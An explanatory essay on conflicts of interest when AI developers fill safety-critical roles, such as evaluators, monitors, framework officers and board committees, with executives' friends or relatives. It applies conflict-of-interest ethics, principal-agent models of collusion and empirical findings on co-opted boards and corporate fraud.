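# Conflicts of interest in staffing safety-critical roles at AI developers

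## What is a conflict of interest in a safety role?

A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as money, family or career, could distort a judgement that other people trust someone to make. The idea has a long history in law, medicine and accounting, where trustees, doctors and auditors make decisions for people who cannot easily check them. It also applies to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety-critical role is any post whose holder assesses, monitors or can block risky AI development or release. People in these roles test whether a model is dangerous, watch how staff use it and object when a release looks unsafe.

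An affiliated appointee is someone in a safety role who is a relative, friend or former colleague of the executive whose decisions they are supposed to check, or who has money or a career at stake in keeping that executive's favour. Such a tie is a reason to look closely at the arrangement, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### The roles and what they can do

Outsiders depend heavily on the people in safety roles. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unpredictably and go undetected, and that the risks are hard to assess even for specialists. Someone inside the company has to look for these risks and report what they find. Titles and powers differ between companies, but five roles cover most of the safety work.

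| Role | What the holder can see | What the holder can report | What the holder can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation staff | Test results before release, including results that never leave the company | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and how sure the testers are | Usually nothing directly |
| Monitors of internal AI use | Records of what employees, executives and AI agents do with models inside the company | Misuse, odd patterns of access, models acting outside their instructions | Sometimes an account or a running task |
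| Security staff | Who can reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the systems around them | Break-ins, theft, unauthorised copying | Access to systems |
| Officer in charge of the safety framework | Evaluation results, planned precautions and the case for release | Whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the precautions suffice | Training or release, if the company gives the officer that power |
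| Board safety committee | What managers bring to it, and whatever else it asks for | Its findings, to the full board and sometimes to the public | Release, if its mandate allows |

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. The best-known board committee is the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices and model releases at OpenAI.

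The roles in this table with more power have less direct knowledge. Evaluation staff see the raw results but can stop very little. A board committee may be able to stop a release, but it knows mostly what other people choose to tell it. A conflicted person in the middle, such as the framework officer, can therefore matter more than the job title suggests.

Most listed companies organise risk management with the three lines model, which Schuett applies to AI developers. The first line is the teams that make and sell the product, who are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives those teams specialist help, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit. It checks whether the company's risk management works, and it reports to the board of directors rather than to senior management. At an AI developer, research and product teams would belong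 to the first line and the framework officer to the second. Evaluation staff could belong to either, depending on whether they answer to the people whose models they test. Separating the lines does little good if one executive fills posts in both with close associates, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture even the third line.

### Primary and secondary interests

Much of the current vocabulary for conflicts of interest comes from a 1993 article on money in medicine by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on medical practice and research, draws on his work and defines a conflict using three elements. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional role, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include financial gain, advancement,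 recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. The conflict itself is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or action on the primary one.

In a safety-critical role, the primary interest is to judge accurately how dangerous a model is and so protect the people it could harm. Secondary interests include wanting a promotion or wanting a friend's company to do well. The National Academies consider most secondary interests legitimate and even desirable, within limits, and object only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules tend to focus on money because it is easier to measure than friendship, not because it corrupts more.

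The philosopher Michael Davis had reached a similar position in 1982. He argued that a person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on them to exercise judgement on that other person's behalf, and they have an interest that tends to interfere with exercising it properly. Davis uses "judgement" to mean decisions that no formula settles, where competent people can disagree without either being plainly wrong. He gives the example of a father who referees his son's football match. The father does not know whether he will be too soft on his son, too hard, or as fair as a stranger, only that he is a less reliable referee than an equally competent stranger would be.

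Safety evaluation involves a great deal of judgement in this sense. Evaluators don't need it to read a score off an automated test, but they do need it to decide whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a hidden capability, or whether a worrying result was a fluke.

Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, argues that these definitions were unnecessary because the term had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy long before medical writers began to complain that it had none. Legal history gives him some support. In 1805 the English judge Lord Eldon held that a trustee must not be in a position to profit from the trust, whether or not he actually profited, partly because a court could rarely discover what had really happened. Thompson's vocabulary is still useful for safety roles because it requires us to state a role's purpose before asking what might interfere with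 it.

### Conflict, bias and misconduct

A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's position, and it exists whether or not the secondary interest affects their judgement. Bias means that the interest has actually skewed their judgement. Misconduct is a breach of a rule or duty, such as hiding a test result. A framework officer who is married to the head of product has a conflict from the day of the appointment, but may spend a whole career without bias or misconduct.

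The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* notes that unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased people do not know that their behaviour has changed. A sincere promise to be fair therefore gives little assurance, since someone can mean it and still be biased.

People accused of a conflict of interest often ask critics to look at their motives or their record. The National Academies answer that outsiders can seldom establish motives, and that seriously trying to would badly invade people's privacy. A better objection, that critics should judge the decision itself and ignore the decider's ties, faces two difficulties. Many of the people a decision affects lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have the knowledge may be able to judge it only after the damage has occurred. Both difficulties are acute in AI, where the public does not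 see the internal tests and a released model may already have done harm by the time independent researchers finish studying it.

Some hard choices in safety work are conflicts between duties rather than conflicts of interest. For example, an evaluator who has promised confidentiality may find something the public ought to know. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation, because neither duty is a secondary interest.

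Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies measure by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. Harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how many people the consequences reach, and how accountable the person is to others. By these criteria, a chief executive's close friend who alone decides whether a model is safe to release has a severe conflict, while a friend who maintains test software and whose work others review has a mild one. A severe conflict may still be tolerable if the benefit is large and safeguards reduce the risk. For instance, the National Academies accept that a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery may need to help design an early trial because nobody else knows how to use the product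 safely. A developer could make the same argument for a friend, but it would need to show that the friend's expertise is rare.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Conflicts of interest threaten independence. *The Ethical Importance of Conflicts of Interest* (Dilworth, 1994) describes independence as a central concept in accounting, where auditors gain it by reducing actual and possible conflicts. A person is independent in fact if she can judge without undue influence, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider would believe she can.

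The appearance of a conflict matters because it is often all that outsiders can examine. They can learn that a framework officer is the chief executive's sister, but they cannot see whether this affects her judgement. The Office of Research Integrity's *Foundation Text* accordingly describes a conflict as apparent when a reasonable person would think that a professional's judgement is likely to suffer.

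The National Academies object, with good reason, to the phrase "appearance of conflict". It suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody acts badly, and it lets uninformed people cast suspicion on proper conduct. They would limit the charge to circumstances that a policy specifies in advance, based on past experience. This position is closer to the reasonable-outsider test than it looks, if the outsider knows the relevant facts. Such a person would be troubled by an undisclosed marriage but not by a shared surname.

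### Five kinds of tie

The ties that matter here are family, friendship or a shared career, money, dependence for pay and promotion, and shared belief. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Conflict of Interest* lists similar interests that can get in the way of sound research, including career advancement, fame, power, family and friendships.

Family ties are the easiest to define, and a spouse usually brings a financial interest too, since couples tend to share their wealth. Ties of friendship or shared career are harder to define. They include ties between co-founders of an earlier company, and between an executive and colleagues who have followed them from one employer to the next. Financial interests include salary, bonuses and equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, whose value may rise if a release succeeds. Dependence means that someone else decides a person's pay, promotion or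 continued employment.

Dilworth argues that a private interest can sometimes support a public duty. Investors, for example, like fund managers to put their own money into the fund they recommend. Similarly, an evaluator who owns shares in the developer has a motive to prevent a disaster that would ruin it. But Dilworth treats an auditor who owns stock in the audited business differently, because that auditor has a motive to suppress bad news. The evaluator looks more like the auditor, because a delayed launch costs shareholders money soon and almost certainly, whereas a disaster may never happen and may mostly hurt people who own no shares.

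Shared belief is the hardest tie to handle. An executive and a safety officer may both think that their company must build powerful AI before less careful rivals do, which can make every delay look dangerous. The University of Alaska Fairbanks also counts the opposite case, a clash between an employee's personal values and the institution's mission, as a conflict of interest. Nobody can judge risk without convictions of some kind, so agreeing with an executive is not in itself a conflict. It becomes a concern when the executive selects for agreement and passes over candidates who would have argued.

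Nearly all of a developer's employees have financial ties to it and depend on it for their careers, and many hold equity or share its mission. A rule against all such ties would leave the developer with almost no safety staff of its own. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that conflicts of interest are built into many professional relationships, even without outside financial or personal connections.

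Unlike these common ties, an executive's personal tie adds loyalty to the particular person under scrutiny. An employee with shares wants the company to prosper and may conclude that it would do so under a different chief executive, but the chief executive's brother is much less likely to conclude this. Personal ties can also last after a safety officer resigns and no longer depends on the company. And they are often invisible, whereas everyone knows that employees draw salaries and can discount what they say accordingly. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) provides some experimental support for this worry. It found that affiliation with an interested party easily influences people's judgements. The study looked at affiliation in general, so it does not show how strong the effect would be in a professional safety team with written procedures.

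### Accountability, and where a tie can break it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The forum receives information about the actor's conduct and can ask questions and judge the answers. The actor may then face consequences, such as formal penalties, a lost reputation or a veto over the actor's decision. On Bovens's account, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because no particular body has to examine it.

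At a hypothetical company, the chief executive puts an old friend, the co-founder of his previous business, in charge of the safety framework. The framework requires extra safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of computer-hacking tasks. Two weeks before a launch, the evaluation staff record a score of 46 per cent and suspect that a more thorough test would show the model passing the threshold.

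The friend writes the summary for the board safety committee. She correctly reports that the model falls below the threshold, but leaves out the testers' doubts because she thinks they are speculative. The testers may have already softened those doubts because they know about the friendship. Either way, the committee doesn't get the information it needed.

At the meeting, a director asks how firm the result is. The committee has no laboratory or testers of its own, so the question goes to the friend, who says, and believes, that the team did careful work. The question is sensible, but the directors cannot judge her answer without a second source. If she sat on the committee herself, the problem would instead be that she might never ask.

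Suppose a tester goes around her and the full story comes out. The framework lets her hold the launch, but she grants a temporary exception. The committee later asks her to review whether the chief executive put improper pressure on the staff, and she recommends no action. According to Bovens, being held to account differs from volunteering information because sanctions are possible, even if no one imposes them. If the chief executive can be confident that his friend will never use her powers against him, he no longer faces that possibility, even though the policy still gives her those powers.

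Each of her choices has a reasonable defence, such as the fact that 46 is less than 50. Someone with no tie to the chief executive might have made the same choices in her post. The friendship can even help, since a chief executive may accept a warning from an old friend that he would dismiss from a newcomer. The directors cannot tell whether the friendship biased her choices, made no difference or helped, because almost everything they know about the case came through her.

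## What does principal-agent theory predict when an executive chooses the monitor?

Principal-agent theory is the economics of people who act for others but have aims of their own. It predicts that a close tie between an executive and his monitor has two opposing effects. The tie makes it harder to get the monitor to report bad news, because the executive has more ways to reward silence. But the executive may also tell a friend things he would keep from a stranger. The theory does not determine which effect is larger. It does suggest that an executive who chooses alone will tend to pick someone friendlier to him than the people relying on the monitor would want, and sometimes someone less able.

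### Why organisations separate doing from checking

In the simplest case, a principal hires an agent to do a job but cannot watch everything the agent does or write a contract that covers every situation. Shareholders may want profit, for example, while the manager they hire wants to run a larger company. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) calls the costs of this mismatch "agency costs". They include what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the losses that remain because preventing them would cost more than it saved. On this view, conflicts of interest are normal. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on Jensen's work, explains that different kinds of organisation suit different activities because they limit such conflicts at different costs.

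In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) examine how organisations keep these costs down when the people who make decisions do not own the business. They distinguish "decision management", which is proposing decisions and carrying them out, from "decision control", which is approving decisions, measuring the results and handing out rewards. Where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, Fama and Jensen expect the organisations that survive to give management and control to different people. Auditors apply the same idea when they recommend that the employee who sends out bills should not also record customers' payments.

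The three lines model applies a similar division to AI developers. If the executive who runs the product teams also puts a close friend in charge of approving releases, the same loyalties may influence all four steps.

Separation also requires that information reach the people in control. Fama and Jensen point out that colleagues learn a lot about one another's work simply by working together, and that a good board uses this knowledge. They therefore expect that, in practice, only the board can dismiss the senior managers who sit on it, so that those managers need not fear reprisals from other managers. They also think staff value this mutual scrutiny if they believe the people judging them are unbiased. A friendship between the chief executive and the person judging the testers undermines that belief.

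Fama and Jensen make an exception to separating management from control for small businesses where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge. It is more efficient for those people to do both, provided that they also own most of the business. Relatives can sensibly own the rest, because family members deal with one another in many ways over many years and so are well placed to monitor and discipline each other. This argument supports a family monitor only if the family bears the losses. Even a founder who owned all of an AI company would not bear most of the harm from a release that hurt people outside it.

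### A supervisor who can hide evidence

The two-party problem leaves out the monitor's own interests. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1986, added a third party and allowed private deals. His central theme is that coalitions within an organisation can seriously damage its efficiency by reducing supervisors' effort and communication up the hierarchy.

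In Tirole's model, the principal owns a business and lacks the time or knowledge to watch the agent who does the work. Output depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on whether conditions are easy or hard. The agent knows the conditions, but the principal sees only the output. When conditions are easy, the agent can therefore slack off, claim they were hard and collect pay he has not earned.

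The principal hires a supervisor to find out what the conditions are. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which she can show or conceal but cannot forge. The principal decides in advance how the supervisor's and the agent's wages will depend on the output and the supervisor's report. The supervisor and the agent can then make a side deal that the principal never sees.

If the supervisor's evidence shows that conditions were hard, the agent wants the principal to see it and she has no reason to hide it, so she acts as the agent's advocate. If it shows that conditions were easy, the agent stands to lose his unearned pay, so he will offer her part of it to stay silent. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for a damaging report as the agent would pay her to suppress it. Under the principal's best contract, no collusion takes place, but the possibility of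 it still costs him money. He has to pay the supervisor more, and he has to weaken the agent's incentives so that there is less unearned pay to share with her.

For a safety role, the agent is the executive, the supervisor is the safety officer, and the principal is whoever the officer is supposed to protect. The "conditions" are how dangerous the model is. Any officer, even a close friend of the executive, will promptly report evidence that a model is safe, because everyone at the developer wants it known. Only evidence of danger sets her tie to the executive against her duty to report. A run of accurate, reassuring reports from an affiliated officer is therefore weak evidence of what she would do with an alarming result.

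The monitor's reward in the side deal can be a promotion, a place in the executive's next company or continued friendship instead of money. Collusion in the theory includes unspoken understandings as well as explicit ones.

A supervisor can also collude with the agent by agreeing not to monitor. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring before she has found anything. It shows that the principal can ignore this risk if supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. Safety testing often doesn't meet that condition, because a thorough search for a hidden capability takes skilled people and time and may find nothing. An officer who never orders the harder test also produces no result that she could later be caught suppressing.

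### The price of silence

A simple calculation shows how a tie changes the monitor's choice. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that hiding a bad report is worth G = 100 to the executive, perhaps because a launch goes ahead on time. He can pass a share k of that value to the monitor as favours. If the monitor hides the report, there is a probability p that someone finds out and imposes a penalty F. If she reports, she receives a reward R. She reports when

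R + pF ≥ kG

Suppose there is no reward, the chance of discovery is 10% and the penalty is 200, so the expected penalty is 0.1 × 200 = 20. Suppose also that the monitor's silence is worth 100. A stranger can collect only a fifth of that in favours (k = 0.2), or 20, so the penalty is just enough to make her report. A close associate can collect four-fifths (k = 0.8), or 80, which is 60 more than the expected penalty.

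The value of k would be higher for an associate because neither side can enforce a corrupt promise in court, so the deal depends on trust. A stranger has to trust an executive she barely knows to return the favour a year later, and repaying her with a sudden promotion may attract attention. Old friends have a record of keeping promises to each other and many ordinary occasions for doing so. Fama and Jensen see the many dealings between family members over a long period as an advantage, but such dealings also make favours easier to repay. A friend may also mind the executive's losses as if they were partly her own, which has the same effect on her choice as a larger k.

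Economists treat the value lost on the way to the monitor as the transaction cost of collusion. In the model that Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort present in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, this cost depends on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervision is, among other things. So k describes a relationship in a particular situation, and the same two people may collude over one report but not another.

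A board could close the associate's gap by paying her a reward of 60, by raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%, or by raising the penalty from 200 to 800. It could also combine a reward of 20 with a 30% chance of discovery. None of these is easy. A reward for bad news invites exaggeration unless the evidence is hard to fake, and a penalty can't exceed what the employee has to lose.

The executive can also punish a monitor who reports. If he controls her pay and can make her lose 60 by blocking a promotion, a stranger is in the same position as the close associate.

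| Monitor | Favours for hiding the report | Punishment for reporting it | Expected penalty for hiding it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger the executive cannot punish | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Close associate the executive cannot punish | 80 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Stranger the executive can punish | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

Replacing the friend with a stranger therefore achieves nothing in this example if the stranger's career depends on the same executive. Higher stakes can also sway a stranger whose job is safe. If hiding the report is worth 1,000, then the favours offered to her are worth 200 and her gap is 180, compared with 780 for the associate. Safeguards that work for a routine release may therefore fail for the release that matters most to the company.

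The inequality has no term for conscience. Many people would report a dangerous model without any reward, even if they suffered for it, and guilt about staying silent equivalent to 60 would close the associate's gap by itself. Some executives choose friends because they know them to be honest. The theory doesn't predict how common such honest monitors are, but it shows how much a company relies on their honesty.

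### Why an executive may tell a friend more

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor can find evidence without help, but often she cannot. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) starts from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and relies on him for information in both roles. If he tells the directors what he knows, he gets better advice, but they are also more likely to overrule him, and he values being in charge. A more independent board is more willing to overrule him, so past a certain level of independence he stops sharing information.

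In the model, the chief executive knows which set of projects is worth investigating. Directors have time to investigate only one set, so if he does not tell them which, their work is wasted. Write V for the average loss from choosing a project without the board's knowledge, and v for the smaller loss that remains once the board has advised him. Let I stand for the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b for the value he places on control. He shares his information when

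V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v)

The left side is what the executive gains from better advice. On the right, I × v is the increase in the chance that the board takes over the decision, and b − v is his net loss if it does, since he loses control but an informed board will choose well. A higher I makes the right side larger as long as he values control enough. At some level of independence the two sides are equal, and above that level he tells the board nothing.

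Adams and Ferreira argue that a board may be unable to punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need and so cannot tell whether he is hiding something or has nothing to report. The argument also applies to a safety committee, whose members may not know which tests the staff could have run.

The executive may also give more weight to a friend's advice. A board whose aims differ from his has a motive to slant its advice to steer him, so he discounts what it says. Adams and Ferreira show that advice improves as the two sides' preferences converge.

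Rare expertise is a further argument for an affiliated monitor, and it can make even a severe conflict tolerable. Many of the few people who know how to test the most capable models have worked together, so a developer that refused to appoint former colleagues could end up with an independent monitor who did not understand the tests. Fama and Jensen similarly consider it natural for managers to nominate outside directors when internal control works well, because managers know what expertise the board lacks.

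These arguments apply less well when the executive chooses the monitor. In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders choose either the most independent board that the chief executive will still share information with, or a fully independent one, accepting that he won't. A chief executive who picks the board himself has no reason not to choose a friendlier one.

The executive would also have to value control very highly to hide information from a fully independent board. With the range of biases that Adams and Ferreira allow, their formulas imply that he would do so only if he valued control at more than about 24 times V, the average loss from choosing without information. The threshold is this high partly because, on the scale they chose for the cost of monitoring, sharing information raises the board's chance of taking over by less than 3 percentage points. The model shows that a friendly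 board can be best but gives no reason to think that it usually is.

The argument also doesn't apply equally to all safety roles. A board committee depends on executives for nearly everything it knows, so being a little friendlier to them may help it learn much more. An evaluator with direct access to a model can run her own tests whether or not the chief executive likes talking to her. Adams and Ferreira also find that the trade-off disappears if one body advises and another monitors, as in countries where companies have separate management and supervisory boards. A developer could likewise keep the executive's trusted friend as an adviser and give someone else the power to stop a release.

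### When is a better-informed insider worth having?

A second example combines the two effects. Suppose an affiliated insider spots 80% of the problems in a model, because people tell her things and she knows where to look. An independent outsider spots only 50%, but reports 95% of what she spots. Out of 1,000 problems, the outsider spots 500 and reports 475. The insider spots 800, so she does better than the outsider only if she reports more than about 59% of them (475 ÷ 800).

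On these numbers, the insider can withhold two in five of the problems she finds and still report more to the board than the outsider would. Anyone who thinks friendship only slightly softens a monitor's judgement should therefore prefer the friend.

This calculation treats every problem as equally important, but how much the executive gains from silence depends on the stakes. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 problems are minor and 100 are serious, and the insider spots 80% of each kind. She has no reason to hide the minor problems, so she reports all 720 she finds. The serious ones would delay the launch, and she reports none of the 80 she finds. Her overall reporting rate is 90%, far above the break-even point, and she appears much more productive than the outsider. Yet the outsider, if she is equally good with both kinds, reports 47 or 48 of the serious problems. To judge its affiliated monitor,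 a company has to look at the reports that go against the executive's interests.

A developer might also employ both an insider and an outsider. If the insider reports only half of the problems she spots, she reports 40% of all problems, while the outsider reports 47.5%. If they find problems independently, together they report 1 − (0.6 × 0.525), or 68.5%. If they rely on the same tests and briefings, the combined share will be lower, because they will tend to miss the same problems.

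### Who gets the job

The calculations above take the monitor's ability and loyalty as given. An executive who appoints the monitor can choose both, and he may not need to offer favours if he picks someone who would never report him.

Boards rarely hand over this choice completely. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach treat it as a negotiation between the chief executive and the existing directors over who will fill each vacancy. The chief executive's bargaining power comes from seeming more able than possible replacements. Kim, Graham and Leary point out in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* that a board may therefore become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays.

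It can be reasonable for directors to watch a chief executive less closely when he has made good decisions for years and they do not want to lose him. At an AI developer, though, he may have earned his reputation by building products and raising money, and then use it to gain influence over who judges safety. Commercial success is weak evidence that he will choose those people well. The bargaining model implies that monitors may be weakest at the most successful companies, where outsiders have the fewest obvious reasons to worry.

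When executives choose their own monitors, evidence from other companies is also harder to interpret. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, in a survey of research on boards, suggest that the results of many studies reflect both how companies select directors and what the directors then do. For example, a strong chief executive may have both friendly directors and good results without either causing the other.

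Favouritism, the subject of a 1996 article by the economists Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel, can lead an executive to appoint an affiliated person without any bargaining or plan to escape scrutiny. An executive who has to judge people by impression will tend to think well of those he likes. He may promote a friend and sincerely believe that she was the best candidate. The damage can spread well beyond that appointment, because other employees notice who gets promoted, and some of them conclude that pleasing the executive will help their careers more than finding faults in his project.

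A leader may also deliberately choose loyalty over ability. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, model a ruler who needs a vizier, or chief minister, to protect him from plotters. A competent vizier is better at telling dangerous plotters from hopeless ones, but this also lets him recognise when changing sides would benefit him. A mediocre vizier is a safer subordinate because he can't judge this. Egorov and Sonin find that weak and vulnerable rulers in particular give up competence for loyalty. Promises and threats are less useful to such a ruler because he can punish a traitor only if he survives.

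Unlike dictators, chief executives have courts and boards that limit what they can do. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists described the paper as a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. But *Director independence as strategic behavior* (Wagner, 2007) reaches a similar result for companies. In its model, a loyal board approves a project that loses money but benefits the chief executive personally. Competent directors help him make better decisions, so he has some reason to want them, but he can get loyalty more easily from a less competent board.

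The same reasoning applies to a safety officer. A very good one can tell which of fifty anomalous test results would stop a launch, and she probably has job offers elsewhere. An executive who feels secure can accept the risk of hiring her, and may want to, since she could save him from a disaster. One who is fighting for his job has more to fear from what she might find and say. The trade-off between loyalty and competence would therefore be sharpest when a company is in trouble, which is also when people outside the company most need a capable monitor.

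Selection for loyalty also weakens the case for the insider, which rested on her spotting 80% of problems. If the executive has passed over abler candidates and his choice spots only 60%, she has to report more than 79% of the problems she finds to beat the outsider. If she spots 50%, as the outsider does, she has to report more than 95%. Choosing a friend may therefore be worth some loss of candour, but only if the friend is an expert.

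### Where an AI developer breaks the assumptions

In all the company models, the monitor protects the owner of the business, whereas a safety officer protects people who own no part of the company and may never have heard of it. If the public is the principal, it does not hire the officer or set her pay, and it has no contract with her to enforce. The contract that prevents collusion in Tirole's model requires someone to offer the supervisor more for a damaging report than the agent can offer for silence, but at an AI developer, the executive whom the safety officer monitors may also set her salary.

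A board can represent the public, but its directors also have duties to the company and may want to launch a product as much as the executive does. They may also lack the knowledge to use their powers. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. If the officer who briefs a committee is close to the executive, the committee keeps its formal authority, but much of the real authority returns to the executive.

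Market pressure on directors does little to protect the public. Fama and Jensen argue that outside directors stay honest partly to protect their reputations, and that a hostile takeover is the last resort when they fail. But share prices and takeovers respond to harm that reaches shareholders, and may not respond at all to a risk that falls on others, particularly if the harm has not yet happened.

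Penalties also deter much less when harms are rare. The stranger in the first illustration reported because she faced a 10% chance of losing 200. If a hidden flaw has only a 1% chance of coming to light, the expected penalty falls from 20 to 2, so she has a gap of 18 and the associate's gap grows to 78. Closing these gaps would take a penalty of 2,000 for the stranger and 8,000 for the associate.

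We can learn little from a monitor's record in such conditions. Suppose that one release in 50 has a dangerous flaw that will become apparent after launch, and that the officer never reports anything. She still has about a 90% chance of a spotless record over five releases (0.98^5 ≈ 0.904). An honest officer who delays a launch over a flaw that would never have caused harm looks worse, so reputation could reward the officer who stays silent.

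Most of the models also compare average gains and losses. A company that approves a bad investment can learn from it and replace whoever was responsible. But if a release does irreversible damage, punishing the officer afterwards repairs nothing, and in an extreme case there may be nobody able to punish her. Egorov and Sonin's ruler has the same difficulty with traitors. The public therefore has reason to value the few reports that might prevent such a release above the total number of problems reported, and to give up some information about ordinary faults to get them.

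Finally, safety evidence is seldom like the evidence in Tirole's model, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. A test score is hard evidence, but the claim that testers did not try hard enough to draw out a capability is a matter of opinion. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that the best contract for a supervisor with such soft information can match the one from the simpler model with hard evidence, so the theory can still be useful when evidence is soft. In their model, however, the supervisor is aware of her information and decides whether to reveal it. A safety officer with an unintentional bias believes she has nothing to reveal, so larger penalties or rewards will not change her report.

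## What happened in other companies where chief executives chose their overseers?

In large American companies, directors and senior managers appointed under the current chief executive tend to oversee him less strictly. Boards with many such directors pay him more and respond less to poor results, and companies with many such managers appear to commit more fraud. Ties to him from school or earlier jobs have more mixed effects, and friendly boards sometimes give better advice. Nearly all of this evidence comes from observational comparisons between companies, so it cannot fully rule out other explanations.

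Listed companies are useful test cases because they must disclose who sits on the board, when each director joined and what the chief executive earns. Outsiders can also measure their failures through evidence such as a falling share price or a fraud case.

### Boards that arrive after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) used data from 1996 to 2010 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US listed companies. It calls directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, on the theory that they feel some allegiance to the person who helped appoint them. Co-option is the share of the board made up of these directors.

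A co-opted director can still count as independent under the usual rules, which look at whether the director works for the company or has other formal links to it. On the average board in the sample, 69% of directors were independent, and 47% were co-opted, meaning they had joined under the current chief executive. The two measures are almost unrelated. The independent share stays at about 69% the longer a chief executive is in the job, while the co-opted share rises because new independent directors replace the old ones.

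A board that monitors well should be more likely to dismiss the chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. Coles and colleagues found this link, but it weakened by almost two-thirds when the co-opted share of the board rose by one standard deviation, from 47% to 79%, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten. When every director was co-opted, the link was only about 7% as strong as on an average board.

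Companies rarely admit to firing someone, so the study counts any chief executive who left before 60 as dismissed. This test is crude because it would include a 55-year-old who left for a better job. In the same estimates, departures before 60 became more common as co-option rose, with performance held constant. The study therefore found that departures were no longer linked to performance, not that co-opted boards always keep their chief executives.

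The findings on independent directors are the most useful for safety roles. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, much like co-opted directors in general. Those who were already on the board when the chief executive arrived, and so had usually helped with the hiring, were associated with lower chief executive pay and a stronger link between poor results and dismissal. The overall share of independent directors explained little. A company that describes its safety committee as independent may therefore have left out whether the members joined before or after the executive they oversee, which matters more.

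Something other than loyalty could explain these results. A long-serving chief executive will have a more co-opted board, but may also be powerful for other reasons. New directors may be slow to act because they lack experience. Coles and colleagues adjusted for both possibilities and got similar results. Neither the chief executive's tenure nor the directors' tenure reproduced the whole pattern by itself.

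In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, Miah and Hasan (2025) found that co-opted boards adopt defences against hostile takeovers, and linked co-opted directors to higher pay for managers and poorer financial performance. A takeover allows new owners to replace managers who run a company badly, so these boards weaken an outside check on the chief executive as well as their own oversight. The effect was milder at companies with better governance and more diverse boards and management.

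### Appointed executives and fraud

A safety officer usually works under the chief executive, as other senior managers do, so evidence about directors may not apply to her. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) covers both directors and senior managers. Its sample includes 2,736 US companies between 1996 and 2006, with 309 fraud cases that named the chief executive. Some of these cases come from records of allegations, so not all of them should be treated as proven.

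For each company and year, the researchers calculated what share of the four most senior executives below the chief executive, and what share of directors, had been appointed during his tenure. They thought these ties could make wrongdoing either more or less likely. Colleagues who feel they owe the chief executive something may go along with wrongdoing or keep quiet about it. But a chief executive who knows his team well may spot fraud early, and people close to him may find it easier to warn him that a plan is illegal.

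On balance, they found that appointments were associated with more fraud and less detection. According to Long (2015), *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*, a review for investment professionals, a company where all four executives got their posts under the current chief executive was 20% more likely to have a fraud than a company where none did, and the fraud was 12% less likely to come to light. The corresponding figures for a board whose members had all joined under the chief executive were 19% and 14%.

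These two effects nearly cancel out in a count of known frauds. If 50 of 1,000 companies commit fraud and half of the frauds are discovered, there are 25 known cases. If the percentages are relative changes, as Long's wording suggests, filling the senior posts with the chief executive's appointees raises the number of frauds to 60 and lowers the chance of discovery from 50% to 44%. That gives about 26 known cases, only one more than before, although ten more companies have committed fraud.

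The result therefore depends heavily on the statistical method, known as a bivariate probit model. It jointly estimates the chance that a company commits fraud and the chance that someone discovers it, which nobody can observe separately. Telling them apart requires factors that affect discovery but not the decision to cheat. An unexpected fall in the share price might be one, because it makes investors look harder at the accounts. If these factors also influence the decision to cheat, researchers may mistake well-hidden fraud for honesty, or the reverse.

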